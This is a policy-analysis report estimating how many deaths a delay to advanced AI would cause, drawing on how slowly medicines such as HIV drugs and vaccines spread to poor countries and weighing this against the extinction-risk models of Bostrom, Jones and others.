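Weaker AI could still help scientists during a pause on advanced AI. If it makes progress j times as fast, the pass-through falls to 1 − j/k.

| Speed of progress with advanced AI (k) | Pass-through, no AI during the delay | Pass-through, weaker AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 times | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 0.85 |

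Bostrom accepts that specialised AI could bring a medical breakthrough before superintelligence arrives, making the wait much less risky. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait fifty years for superintelligence at less risk than they now face in waiting ten.

Long trials do not lower the pass-through for a cure that nobody has found, because they make both dates in the example later by the same amount. But for a drug already in trials when AI arrives, the pass-through is close to zero. Most drugs approved in the first decade after AI arrives would probably be of this kind, so a delay in its arrival would cause few extra deaths at first and more later.

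The size of k depends mainly on whether discoveries have to wait for one another. If scientists need the human results from one drug before they can design the next, each step takes at least the 10.5 years of trials and review, and even instant laboratory work would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. If they can test hundreds of independent ideas at once, the trials delay progress only once, at the start, and it could then be ten times as fast, as Amodei expects. Ten times as many approvals would require many more trials or a much higher success rate. About 8 per cent of drugs entering phase 1 now win approval, so if the number entering stayed the same, about 80 per cent would have to succeed.

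Past advances in research tools suggest a lower figure. McCarty notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. American regulators approved 24 new drugs in 2001 and 50 in 2021, so approvals roughly doubled while sequencing became more than 100,000 times cheaper. But sequencing is only one step in research, and advanced AI would do nearly all of a scientist's work. A pass-through of 0.3 to 0.9 covers the cases from fully sequential to fully parallel research. The pass-through would be lower still if weaker AI kept improving medicine during the delay.

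## How long new medicines take to reach poor countries

Most of the world's people have waited many years for new medicines, and the wait has two parts. The arrival lag is the time from a product's first approval in a high-income country to its first use by a public programme in a low-income one. The spread time is the time from that first use until the product's reach, the fraction of people needing it who get it, passes one half worldwide.

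| Product | First approval in a rich country | First programme in a low-income country | Arrival lag (years) | Reach passes half | Spread time (years) | Latest reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1981 | 1986, Gambia | 5 | about 2005 | 19 | 84% |
| Hib vaccine | 1987 | 1997, Gambia | 10 | about 2013 | 16 | 78% |
| HIV treatment (three drugs) | 1996 | 1998, Uganda | 2 | about 2016 | 18 | 78% |
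| Artemisinin combinations for malaria | 1999 | 2003, Zambia | 4 | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Pneumococcal vaccine for infants | 2000 | 2009, Rwanda | 9 | about 2021 | 12 | 71% |
| Rotavirus vaccine | 2006 | 2012, Rwanda and Malawi | 6 | about 2022 | 10 | 61% |
| Covid vaccines | December 2020 | around the end of 2020, Guinea | under 1 | late 2021 | under 1 | about 70% |
| Lenacapavir to prevent HIV | June 2025 | December 2025, Eswatini and Zambia | 0.5 | not yet | not yet | under 0.1% |

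Hib is a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia in young children. The latest figures for childhood vaccines are for 2025 and come from WHO's *Immunization coverage*, and those for HIV treatment come from UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026). The years in which vaccine coverage passed one half come from older WHO and UNICEF estimates, which the agencies keep revising, so those years could be off by one or two. Eswatini and Zambia are slightly too rich to count as low-income. Uganda and Mozambique are low-income, and both had received lenacapavir by April 2026 but had not started using it, according to the Global Fund (2026), an international fund for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes.

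The total wait for childhood vaccines has shortened, from about 25 years for hepatitis B and Hib to 21 for pneumococcal vaccine and 16 for rotavirus. But the table over-represents products that eventually spread. The HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancer, was approved in 2006 and reached only 33 per cent of girls in 2025.

Nobody has a good count of the people who need artemisinin combinations, because many children with fever never see a health worker and so never have a malaria test. The drugs also arrived late because of their price. In 2004 a group of malaria researchers accused the WHO and the Global Fund of paying for chloroquine in countries where the parasite had become resistant to it, because chloroquine cost about a tenth as much.

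### HIV treatment, 1996 to 2016

In 1996 researchers showed that three drugs taken together could suppress HIV for years, and the American death rate from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. A year's treatment cost $10,000 or more. Uganda began a small programme in 1998, in which most patients paid for their own treatment. Few other African countries followed. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* recounts that UN agencies, academics and major donors all argued against paying for treatment in poor countries and wanted the money to go to prevention.

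The patent holders resisted lower prices, and dozens of them sued the South African government over a law that would have let it import cheaper drugs. In May 2000 five companies offered discounts, but Indian manufacturers could sell for far less. India did not grant patents on medicines until 2005, so its companies could legally copy the drugs and combine several in one pill, according to *Driving a decade of change*. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a year's treatment for $350, which *A Revolution in Treatment for Hepatitis C Infection* puts at about 97 per cent below the original price. The patent holders dropped their lawsuit two months later.

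Cheap HIV drugs did not reach many people until donors paid for them. About 300,000 people were on treatment in 2002, a year after Cipla's offer. The Global Fund began making grants that year, and the American programme PEPFAR followed in 2003. By late 2007 about 3 million people were on treatment and the median price had fallen to about $90 a year, according to *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices*. UNAIDS counts 7.6 million people on treatment in 2010, 16.8 million in 2015 and 32.1 million in 2025, or 23, 47 and 78 per cent of people living with HIV.

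The share of people reached depends on who counts as needing treatment. *Antiretrovirals for low income countries* gives 54 per cent for 2011, counting only patients whose immune systems had already weakened, the group doctors then treated. The table counts everyone with HIV, because the WHO has recommended treatment for all of them since 2015.

AIDS deaths peaked at 2.1 million in 2004, eight years after the three-drug treatment appeared. From 1997 to 2003, some 1.5 to 2 million people died of AIDS each year, or 10 to 14 million in all. *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* found that by 2014 treatment was cutting HIV deaths among South African adults by about 75 per cent. The same cut everywhere from 1997 would have averted about 8 to 10 million deaths, which is a rough upper limit on the number of deaths due to the delay. No programme could have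 achieved that, since the early regimens involved many pills a day and few African clinics could test for the virus.

The best estimates of what was feasible are for South Africa. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki announced that zidovudine, an HIV drug, was too toxic for the government to provide, and he later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. Treatment reached 3 per cent of eligible patients in 2003 and 23 per cent in 2005. *Lost Benefits* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) compared this with a hypothetical programme that started in 2000 with no more than 5 per cent of patients and grew as drugs became cheaper. According to a summary in *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans*, the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths and the loss of about 2.2 million years of life. That is under seven years per person. The delay also led to another 35,000 babies catching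 HIV from their mothers and losing about 46 years of life each.

The later model of South African adults, which covers 2000 to 2014, estimates that treatment averted 1.72 million deaths and that a swift rollout would have averted 2.20 million, or 480,000 more. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods, but both estimate that delay led to hundreds of thousands of deaths in one country that had the money to act sooner.

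### What shortened later waits

After the fight over HIV drugs, companies started to plan for poor countries earlier. American regulators approved Gilead's combination pill for hepatitis C in October 2014, and the company soon offered a 12-week cure in Egypt for $900, about 99 per cent below the American price. It also licensed Indian manufacturers to sell cheap copies in about a hundred countries, an arrangement known as voluntary licensing. Yet the WHO estimated that by the end of 2022 only about a fifth of people with hepatitis C had been treated, and most did not know they were infected. Egypt did much better because it screened most of its adults and treated more than four million people.

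Gavi has probably done the most for vaccines. It combines donors' money with the orders of dozens of poor countries, so manufacturers can count on large sales at low prices. From 2009 donors also promised to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines if companies built enough capacity to supply poor countries. According to Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026), children in the 57 countries it supports now get an average of 65 per cent of the vaccine doses it tracks, which equals the figure for the rest of the world for the first time. The average in Gavi countries has risen by 16 percentage points since 2019. Gavi is reporting on its own work, but the WHO's regional figures support it. Hib vaccine coverage is 94 per cent in the WHO's South-East Asia region and 45 per cent in its richer Western Pacific region, largely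 because China, which is too rich to qualify for Gavi's help, has left the vaccine out of its free national programme.

Checking quality once for many countries also saved time. In 2001 the WHO began to prequalify medicines. It inspects the factory and reviews the data, so that countries with weak regulators, and the donors who buy for them, can rely on its assessment. American regulators set up a similar fast review for PEPFAR's drugs in 2004, according to *Generic and low dose antiretroviral therapy in adults and children*.

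Covid vaccines arrived in poor countries almost as soon as in rich ones, but rich countries had bought most of the early supply in advance, and India, the main supplier for poor countries, stopped exports in the spring of 2021. At the end of that year about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in high-income countries. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccinating 40 per cent of every country's population by the end of 2021 would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths that year. By 2022 supplies were plentiful but demand had fallen, and only about a third of people in low-income countries ever got a dose, compared with 70 per cent of people worldwide.

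### Ordinary medicines still arrive late

Most drugs have no international funder like Gavi or the Global Fund. *Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024* (Wouters and Kuha, 2024) tracked the launch of 119 drugs from the WHO's list of essential medicines in 75 national and regional markets. The median time from a drug's first launch anywhere to its launch in a given country was 2.7 years in high-income countries, 4.5 in upper-middle-income, 6.9 in lower-middle-income and 8.0 in low-income countries. The gap between richer and poorer countries hardly changed over four decades. The study left out drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, so it covers the diseases that international funders mostly ignore.

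Medicines also don't reach everyone who needs them as soon as they go on sale. Simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, went on sale in the United States in 1987 and in Bangladesh in 1999 (Kuha 2025, *Timing of launches of essential medicines across the world*). Many Bangladeshis who would benefit from a statin still don't take one.

Hosting a trial does not guarantee early access either. *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* found that only 22 of 70 countries that hosted trials had access to the resulting drugs five years after American approval. Nearly half of the high-income countries had access, compared with 4 of the 31 middle-income ones.

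The evidence on whether patents keep medicines from poor countries is mixed. India's lack of drug patents made cheap HIV treatment possible. But *Impacts of intellectual property provisions in trade treaties on access to medicine* reports that new drugs took four and a half to five years to reach India in the 2000s, compared with about one year in Germany. It also cites a study in which companies were most likely to launch a drug where they held a patent on it. An unpatented drug may be cheap but have no company willing to register it.

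### Arrival without depth

Economists have found a similar pattern in other technologies. In 2010 Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries had adopted 15 major technologies, from steamships to the internet, an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer ones spread faster. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, distinguished a technology's arrival, such as a country getting its first few telephones, from its intensity of use, such as how many people have one. Over two centuries the adoption lags of poor and rich countries converged, but the gap in intensity widened.

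Childhood vaccines are an exception, since poor countries have largely caught up in using them as well as introducing them. Use still lags only where vaccines are harder to deliver. Worldwide, 84 per cent of infants get three doses of hepatitis B vaccine, but in the WHO's African region, where many mothers give birth at home, only 11 per cent get the dose recommended within a day of birth.

### A vaccine, a daily pill and an operation

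Lifelong drugs are harder to deliver than vaccines, which need a refrigerator, a health worker and a few minutes. A lifelong drug requires a diagnosis, a steady supply and a patient who keeps taking it. *HIV as a chronic disease considerations for service planning in resource-poor settings* warned that the cost grows with success, because patients who survive stay on treatment. If a million people a year start a drug and take it for thirty years, the health service ends up supplying thirty million people at once, while a programme that vaccinates a million babies a year still has only a million to reach each year.

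Surgery is even harder to provide, because it needs a surgeon, an anaesthetist, blood, sterile equipment and reliable electricity in the same place. A *Lancet* commission estimated in 2015 that five billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery, and that the poorest third of the world's population received only 6 per cent of operations.

Cancer treatment would most resemble surgery. Someone has to sample and examine the tumour before treatment starts, and most drugs need hospital supervision. HealthDay's *Availability, Timeliness of Availability of New Cancer Drugs Vary* (2024) reports that more new cancer drugs have launched in richer countries. CAR-T therapy, in which a laboratory re-engineers a patient's own immune cells, won American approval in 2017 at a price of nearly half a million dollars. An Indian version costs roughly a tenth as much, which is still far more than most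 Indian families can afford. A cancer vaccine that worked for everyone would be much easier to deliver.

If an ageing therapy were a drug taken continuously, as mice take rapamycin, it would spread most like blood pressure tablets. Only one in five people with high blood pressure has it under control, decades after the tablets became cheap. An ageing therapy would also have to reach about two billion people aged 50 or over, some sixty times as many as take HIV drugs. But a therapy that visibly made old people younger would be in far greater demand than a tablet that lowers a blood pressure reading, and governments might save money on pensions and care. A gene therapy, like the partial reprogramming now in trials for glaucoma, would need specialists and follow-up, so it would spread more like cancer treatment.

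### Lenacapavir and weight-loss drugs

The HIV prevention drug lenacapavir shows how quickly a new medicine can reach poor countries when companies and donors prepare. Eight months before the drug's approval, Gilead signed royalty-free licences covering 120 countries with six generic manufacturers (WPXI, *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia*). Public injections began in Africa on 1 December 2025, less than six months after American approval. The first generic shipment reached Zambia in November 2026 (Global Fund, *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026). The generic should cost about $40 a year, compared with the American price of $28,000.

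About 6,000 people in five African countries were using lenacapavir at the end of March 2026, while UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need preventive HIV medicine, according to Positively Positive (2026). Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reports that some 135,000 doses had arrived by mid-April, so clinics at first had more than they had used. By November demand far exceeded supply. The Global Fund and the US government aim to reach 3 million people by 2028, or 15 per cent of those in need. Politics has also excluded some people. NDTV's *Fresh Hope* (2025) reports that the US government refused to supply South Africa, which had hosted trials of the drug. International funding for HIV fell by 18 per cent in a year as the rollout began.

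Semaglutide has had no such preparation. American regulators approved it for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021, but neither Gavi nor the Global Fund buys it, and its maker did not license it early, as Gilead did. Cheap copies had to wait for the patents to expire, and the WHO's forecast implies that reach will still be below 10 per cent about twelve years after the first approval.

### Reach after 5, 10 and 20 years

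The ranges below are for the whole world, counting from first approval.

| Type of product | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in one or a few doses | 2–30% | 10–50% | 25–75% |
| Drug taken for life | 1–5% | 3–15% | 15–50% |
| Hospital treatment or surgery | 1–5% | 3–10% | 10–25% |

The low figures for vaccines follow the pneumococcal vaccine for the first ten years and the Hib vaccine at twenty years, when it reached about a quarter of infants. The high figures assume that uptake starts about as fast as it did for covid vaccines in low-income countries, then grows somewhat faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine. For lifelong drugs, the high figure at twenty years matches what HIV treatment achieved with more donor money than any other drug had. The low figures are based on semaglutide and blood pressure tablets.

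The hospital figures are the least certain. High-income countries have about 18 per cent of the world's people. If after twenty years they treat between a half and four fifths of their patients, and other countries treat between 1 and 13 per cent, the treatments reach 10 to 25 per cent of patients worldwide. For diseases of old age the figure would be somewhat higher, because high-income countries have more than 18 per cent of the world's old people. The figures in all three rows would rise faster if AI made poor countries much richer or produced treatments as easy to give as a vaccine.

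## From the death toll to the cost of a year's delay

Barnett reached 680 million deaths by multiplying a yearly total by ten. A more careful estimate treats each of the four groups of deaths separately and counts only the deaths that a delay would leave unprevented:

deaths averted a year = sum over the four groups of (deaths × avertable share × reach)

delay cost = deaths averted a year × pass-through × years of delay

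Suppose a disease kills 10 million people a year, a new drug would save 30 per cent of them if they took it, 40 per cent of patients get it, and each year's delay to AI sets medical progress back 0.6 years. A year's delay then results in 10 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72 million more deaths.

The relevant deaths are those in the years when the cures would have arrived. Barnett's figure of 74 million for 2035 already accounts for baseline progress. Pass-through accounts for the cures that ordinary science would have found later anyway, so the death counts don't need to be reduced further for them.

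### Why slow spread does not shrink the loss

Let A(t) be the number of deaths a year that AI's medicines avert, t years after AI arrives. It starts near zero, rises as more patients get the medicines, and levels off. A delay of d years moves the whole curve d years later. By some later year H, the world without the delay has the benefit of the curve from year 0 to year H, while the delayed world has it only from year 0 to year H − d. The loss is the difference:

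loss by year H = ∫ A(t) dt, from t = H − d to t = H

If the curve has levelled off by then, this is d times the plateau. The slow early years of the rollout cancel out because they occur in both worlds.

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year and a cure eventually reaches 80 per cent of patients. In one case coverage rises steadily to that level over 5 years, and in the other over 25.

| Years since the cure would have arrived | Deaths caused by a one-year delay, 5-year rollout | Deaths caused by a one-year delay, 25-year rollout |
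|---|---|---|
| 5 | 720,000 | 144,000 |
| 10 | 800,000 | 304,000 |
| 20 | 800,000 | 624,000 |
| 30 | 800,000 | 800,000 |

The delay eventually leads to 800,000 more deaths whether the rollout is fast or slow. With the fast rollout, nearly all of these people die within six years, and most are already ill or old when the delay begins. With the slow rollout, the deaths are spread over about 25 years, and many of those who die are young or not yet born during the delay.

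One condition for the result is that the period that matters lasts until the curve levels off. Someone who cares only about people alive now will leave out many of the deaths in the slow rollout, and someone who looks only ten years ahead will count less than half of them.

The formula also fails for total deaths if the people saved soon die of something else. Thirty years after the hypothetical cancer cure for people over 70, yearly deaths were almost back to their old level, so by then a one-year delay would have added only about 2 deaths to the total. But the number of extra people alive leveled off at about 2,000, so the formula still works for years of life if A(t) is the number of extra people alive.

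Delayed research may also catch up. If companies keep building computers during a pause, AI could improve much faster once the pause ends. Bostrom lists this as a danger of pausing, because sudden advances are harder to control. But the faster improvement would also recover some of the lost medical progress.

Finally, a delay to AI may not delay the delivery of treatments. Suppose a country's clinics can't supply a daily drug to most patients before 2050. Those patients would get it in 2050 even if a delay to AI pushed its approval from 2036 to 2037, so the delay wouldn't harm them.

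### A table for one year's delay

The totals below were calculated for this report by multiplying the ranges for each group of deaths by the ranges for reach and pass-through, using death counts for 2023. No source gives these totals.

| Group | Deaths (millions) | New science averts, at full reach (millions) | Reach after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes | 10.3 | 0.9–3.0 | 25–75% |
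| Injuries | 4.9 | 0.3–1.6 | 10–50% |
| Noncommunicable disease before 70 | about 19 | 1.4–4.7 | 15–50% |
| Noncommunicable disease at 70 and over | about 26 | 2.8–9.0 | 15–50% |
| **Total** | **about 60** | **5–18** | |

The figure for noncommunicable disease before 70 covers more than the estimate of 0.9 to 2.6 million for better heart, diabetes and stop-smoking drugs, which left out most cancers. Existing medicine would leave 7 to 13 million deaths in the whole group, and the table assumes that new treatments avert 20 to 36 per cent of them, the same share as for older people. For reach, the table uses the figures for vaccines in the top row and those for lifelong drugs in the bottom two. Nobody has tracked how fast driverless cars or trauma care spread worldwide, so the injuries row uses the low figure for hospital treatment and the high figure for lifelong drugs.

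To avoid double counting, the table has no rows for smoking, polluted air or the delivery gap. If a drug saves an old woman from pneumonia, she is counted only in the top row, even if the drug works by making her immune system younger.

The next table estimates the lives lost to a one-year delay. The last column gives the reduction in extinction risk that would save as many lives in expectation, assuming a population of 8.2 billion. The realistic case multiplies by the reach figures above and by a pass-through of 0.3 to 0.9. The middle estimate uses the midpoint of every range.

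| Case | Deaths (millions) | Share of all deaths | Years of life lost (millions) | Offsetting fall in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every death counts, as in Barnett's calculation | 60 | 100% | 1,810 | 0.73 |
| Science-avertable deaths, full reach | 5–18 | 9–30% | 140–500 | 0.07–0.22 |
| Same, realistic reach and pass-through | 0.3–9 | 0.4–15% | 8–260 | 0.003–0.11 |
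| Middle estimate of the realistic case | 2.5 | 4% | 70 | 0.03 |

The years of life saved are based on 48 years per averted death in the top group, 45 for injuries, 38 for noncommunicable disease before 70 and 12 after it. The top group's figure is below its average of 54 because the deaths new science would prevent there are mostly from pneumonia and covid, and happen late in life. Comparing years instead of deaths lowers the last column by about a quarter, if extinction would take 40 years of life from each person. Using the deaths expected in 2035 would raise every row by about a sixth. Barnett's figure, 68 million deaths a year, is between the total used here and the one expected in 2035.

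The ends of the realistic range are unlikely, because they require every uncertain number to be low or high at once. The range also omits people whom existing vaccines and drugs should have saved but new ones will save instead if the world never closes the delivery gap. Applying the same success rates to all deaths, instead of only those that existing medicine couldn't prevent, gives 14 to 27 million averted deaths at full reach and 1 to 14 million in the realistic case. These higher figures are probably too generous, because patients who live too far from a clinic to get blood pressure pills will often miss new drugs as well.

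Much also depends on ageing.

| What AI does about ageing | Deaths from a one-year delay, full reach (millions) | Realistic reach and pass-through (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5–18 | 0.3–9 |
| Slows it by 10 to 25 per cent | 8–26 | 0.4–12 |
| Gives everyone a 20-year-old's risk of death | 54 | 2–24 |

The figures for slowing ageing assume that people have taken the drug for thirty years, so they are too high for the first decades. The 54 million in the bottom row already includes deaths from all four groups, so that row replaces the whole calculation.

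In online debate, people who accept this framing have proposed thresholds from about 0.01 to 1 percentage point of risk per year of delay. The middle estimate, 0.03 percentage points, is near the bottom of that range, and counting every death puts the threshold near the top.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. A patient who refuses the operation is not safe, because the illness will kill him. His 97 per cent threshold comes from a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If it kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when

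(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where 1,400 and 40 are the average years people have left with and without it. The threshold falls a great deal if success brings less.

| Average remaining life if superintelligence succeeds | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 48 years | 17% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 80 years | 50% |
| 200 years | 80% |
| 1,400 years | 97% |

Halving the risk of death at every age would give roughly the 48 years in the top row. Bostrom also weights years by how good they are. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, the threshold with 60 years would be 67 per cent.

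Launching now or never is an artificial choice, so he also asks how long it is worth waiting for safer AI. Each year of waiting exposes people to a death rate of m₀ and lowers the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate r. After a successful launch the death rate falls to m₁. His expression for the years people can expect if the launch happens at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

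The first part is the life people have before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the long life that follows. Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent a year, which is one divided by the roughly 40 years people have left on average. But most of their deaths lie decades away, and only about 0.73 per cent of the world's people now die each year. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent therefore makes a short wait look more than three times as deadly as it is.

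| Yearly fall in AI risk from safety work | Launch once risk is below, at 2.5% deaths a year | Launch once risk is below, at 0.73% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | 24% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's death rate implies waiting about eight months, while the actual death rate implies waiting nearly twelve years. The twelve-year figure is somewhat too long, because people now alive would age during the wait and die at a higher rate. Even with that correction the wait would be long, whereas Bostrom finds that the best delays are usually short.

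Bostrom tests several other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because the extra centuries count for less. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and safety work that cuts risk by a tenth, the launch point drops from 19 to 15 per cent. People also tend to dislike gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Adding a level of risk aversion typical in health economics lengthens the waits, but he finds that it doesn't overturn the general picture.

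His most detailed model splits the wait into a period before the AI exists and a pause after it does. He assumes that safety research goes fastest in the first weeks and months after researchers have the system to study. Under most of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

### Who gains from speed

Delay is much worse for some people than for others. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the launch rule above implies that a woman of 85 with a 9 per cent chance of dying each year should want the launch once the risk is below 46 per cent. A man of 25 with a 0.1 per cent chance should want to wait until it is below about 0.3 per cent, though his threshold will rise as he ages. Bostrom makes the same point about people who are ill, poor or miserable, who have less to lose if the launch goes wrong.

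Bostrom then argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should move faster than his other models imply, because the old and sick can't wait for AI to become safer. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little, which would give young people the stronger claim and favor a longer delay to protect them. He thinks people undervalue late life because it now comes with illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

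That study shows that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren. Bostrom acknowledges that many would prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects young people's concern for their parents and grandparents to roughly offset this.

### Jones on mortality and money

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI. In his main example, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year and may also cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma).

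| γ | Highest acceptable risk, growth only | Highest acceptable risk, growth and halved death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, money can improve a life only up to a limit. If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1 per cent. A lower death rate has no such limit, and Jones observes that it comes "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both are chances of dying.

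Most of the 25 to 30 per cent follows from a short calculation. People in the model discount the future by 1 per cent a year, in addition to a 1 per cent yearly risk of death. Halving that risk lowers the total rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more, so a society would accept a 25 per cent risk (1 − 1.5/2) to get it. If AI cut deaths by only 9 to 30 per cent, the science-avertable share at full reach, the same calculation would give about 5 to 15 per cent.

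Caring more about the future does not necessarily make people more cautious in this model. With a very low discount rate, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 per cent if AI brings only unlimited wealth and γ is 2. It rises to 91 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. That result depends on an assumption about large populations and long horizons. Jones warns against treating his figures as answers. He treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, which many would dispute. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, so his thresholds are of little help in judging whether a one-year delay is worthwhile.

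*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers spending on safety instead. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, and the average justified level across his simulations is over 8 per cent. These results do not depend on valuing future generations, so someone who counts the deaths of existing people against a pause has the same reason to support large safety budgets, which can lower the risk without postponing any medicine.

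### Objections to the models

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticises Bostrom for counting only the well-being of people alive today, when most people also want humanity to continue. He thinks people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and that it would be paternalistic to tell them they misunderstand their own interests. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

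Bostrom does state in his paper that he sets aside future generations and that his results support no particular policy. Häggström regards these disclaimers as a way to deny responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally. Leaving out future generations matters most for the 97 per cent threshold, which would fall sharply if the survival of humanity had much value of its own. An objection based on consent is harder to make, because a pause also affects people who never agreed to it, including those who would die during it.

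In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch, which raises a different objection. By his simplest formula, killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live 1,400 years would be an improvement. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet killing 97 per cent is arguably better than a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children. A defender can reply that the simplest formula tests only whether average life expectancy rises and ignores fairness, and that choosing to kill people is worse than allowing a dangerous technology. Those points are reasonable, but a defender who makes them concedes that an average is not enough to decide what risk is acceptable.

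The models also leave out ways that AI could go badly without killing everyone. People might survive under a permanent dictatorship, or in conditions worse than death. But Bostrom mentions that some people might survive a launch that went wrong, so losing control could kill fewer people than the models assume.

### An extra year or two

Amodei, who has predicted a century of medical progress in a decade, now wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he argued that safety work needed time to catch up. In *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the Indian Express quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce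 the risk, if companies used the time well.

| Delay | Deaths, middle estimate (millions) | Deaths, realistic range (millions) | Deaths if every death counts (millions) | Offsetting fall in extinction risk, middle estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.1 | 0.01–0.3 | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 0.3–9 | 60 | 0.03 |
| 2 years | 5 | 0.5–18 | 120 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 25 | 3–90 | 600 | 0.3 |

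The deaths during a delay have to be weighed against the risk that the delay removes. If two extra years cut the chance of extinction from 5 to 4 per cent, they would save 82 million lives in expectation. That is far more than the 5 million of the middle estimate, but less than the 120 million if every death is counted. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how many of those deaths AI could prevent.

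Amodei's medical forecast implies more deaths from a year's delay than the middle estimate does. If AI averted half of the 55 million yearly deaths from disease, reached everyone, and made research ten times as fast, a year's delay would lead to about 25 million more deaths. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.3 percentage points. Amodei can consistently favour both fast cures and a slower pace if he expects the extra time to lower the risk by more than that.

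His proposal might also lead to fewer deaths than a full stop would. He doesn't want companies to halt training, and weaker AI that keeps helping scientists would lower the pass-through.

The amount of risk a delay removes depends on what people do with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and is not fixed in advance. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that choices matter but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that a delay that long would require an agreement with China. By the middle estimate, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than 0.3 percentage points of risk. Counting every death raises that threshold to 7.3 points, and only someone who thinks the danger is large could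 expect a delay to remove that much.

A month's delay leads to about the same number of deaths whenever it happens. But if Bostrom's work on timing is right that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, a month's delay at that stage improves safety more than one now.

Anthropic has promised a delay much shorter than a year. Häggström (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the company will wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve later ones. He considers this hopelessly inadequate. If the company waited 14 days for each of six generations of models, and medicine fell behind by the full twelve weeks, the middle estimate would be about 600,000 additional deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by less than 0.01 percentage points would offset them.
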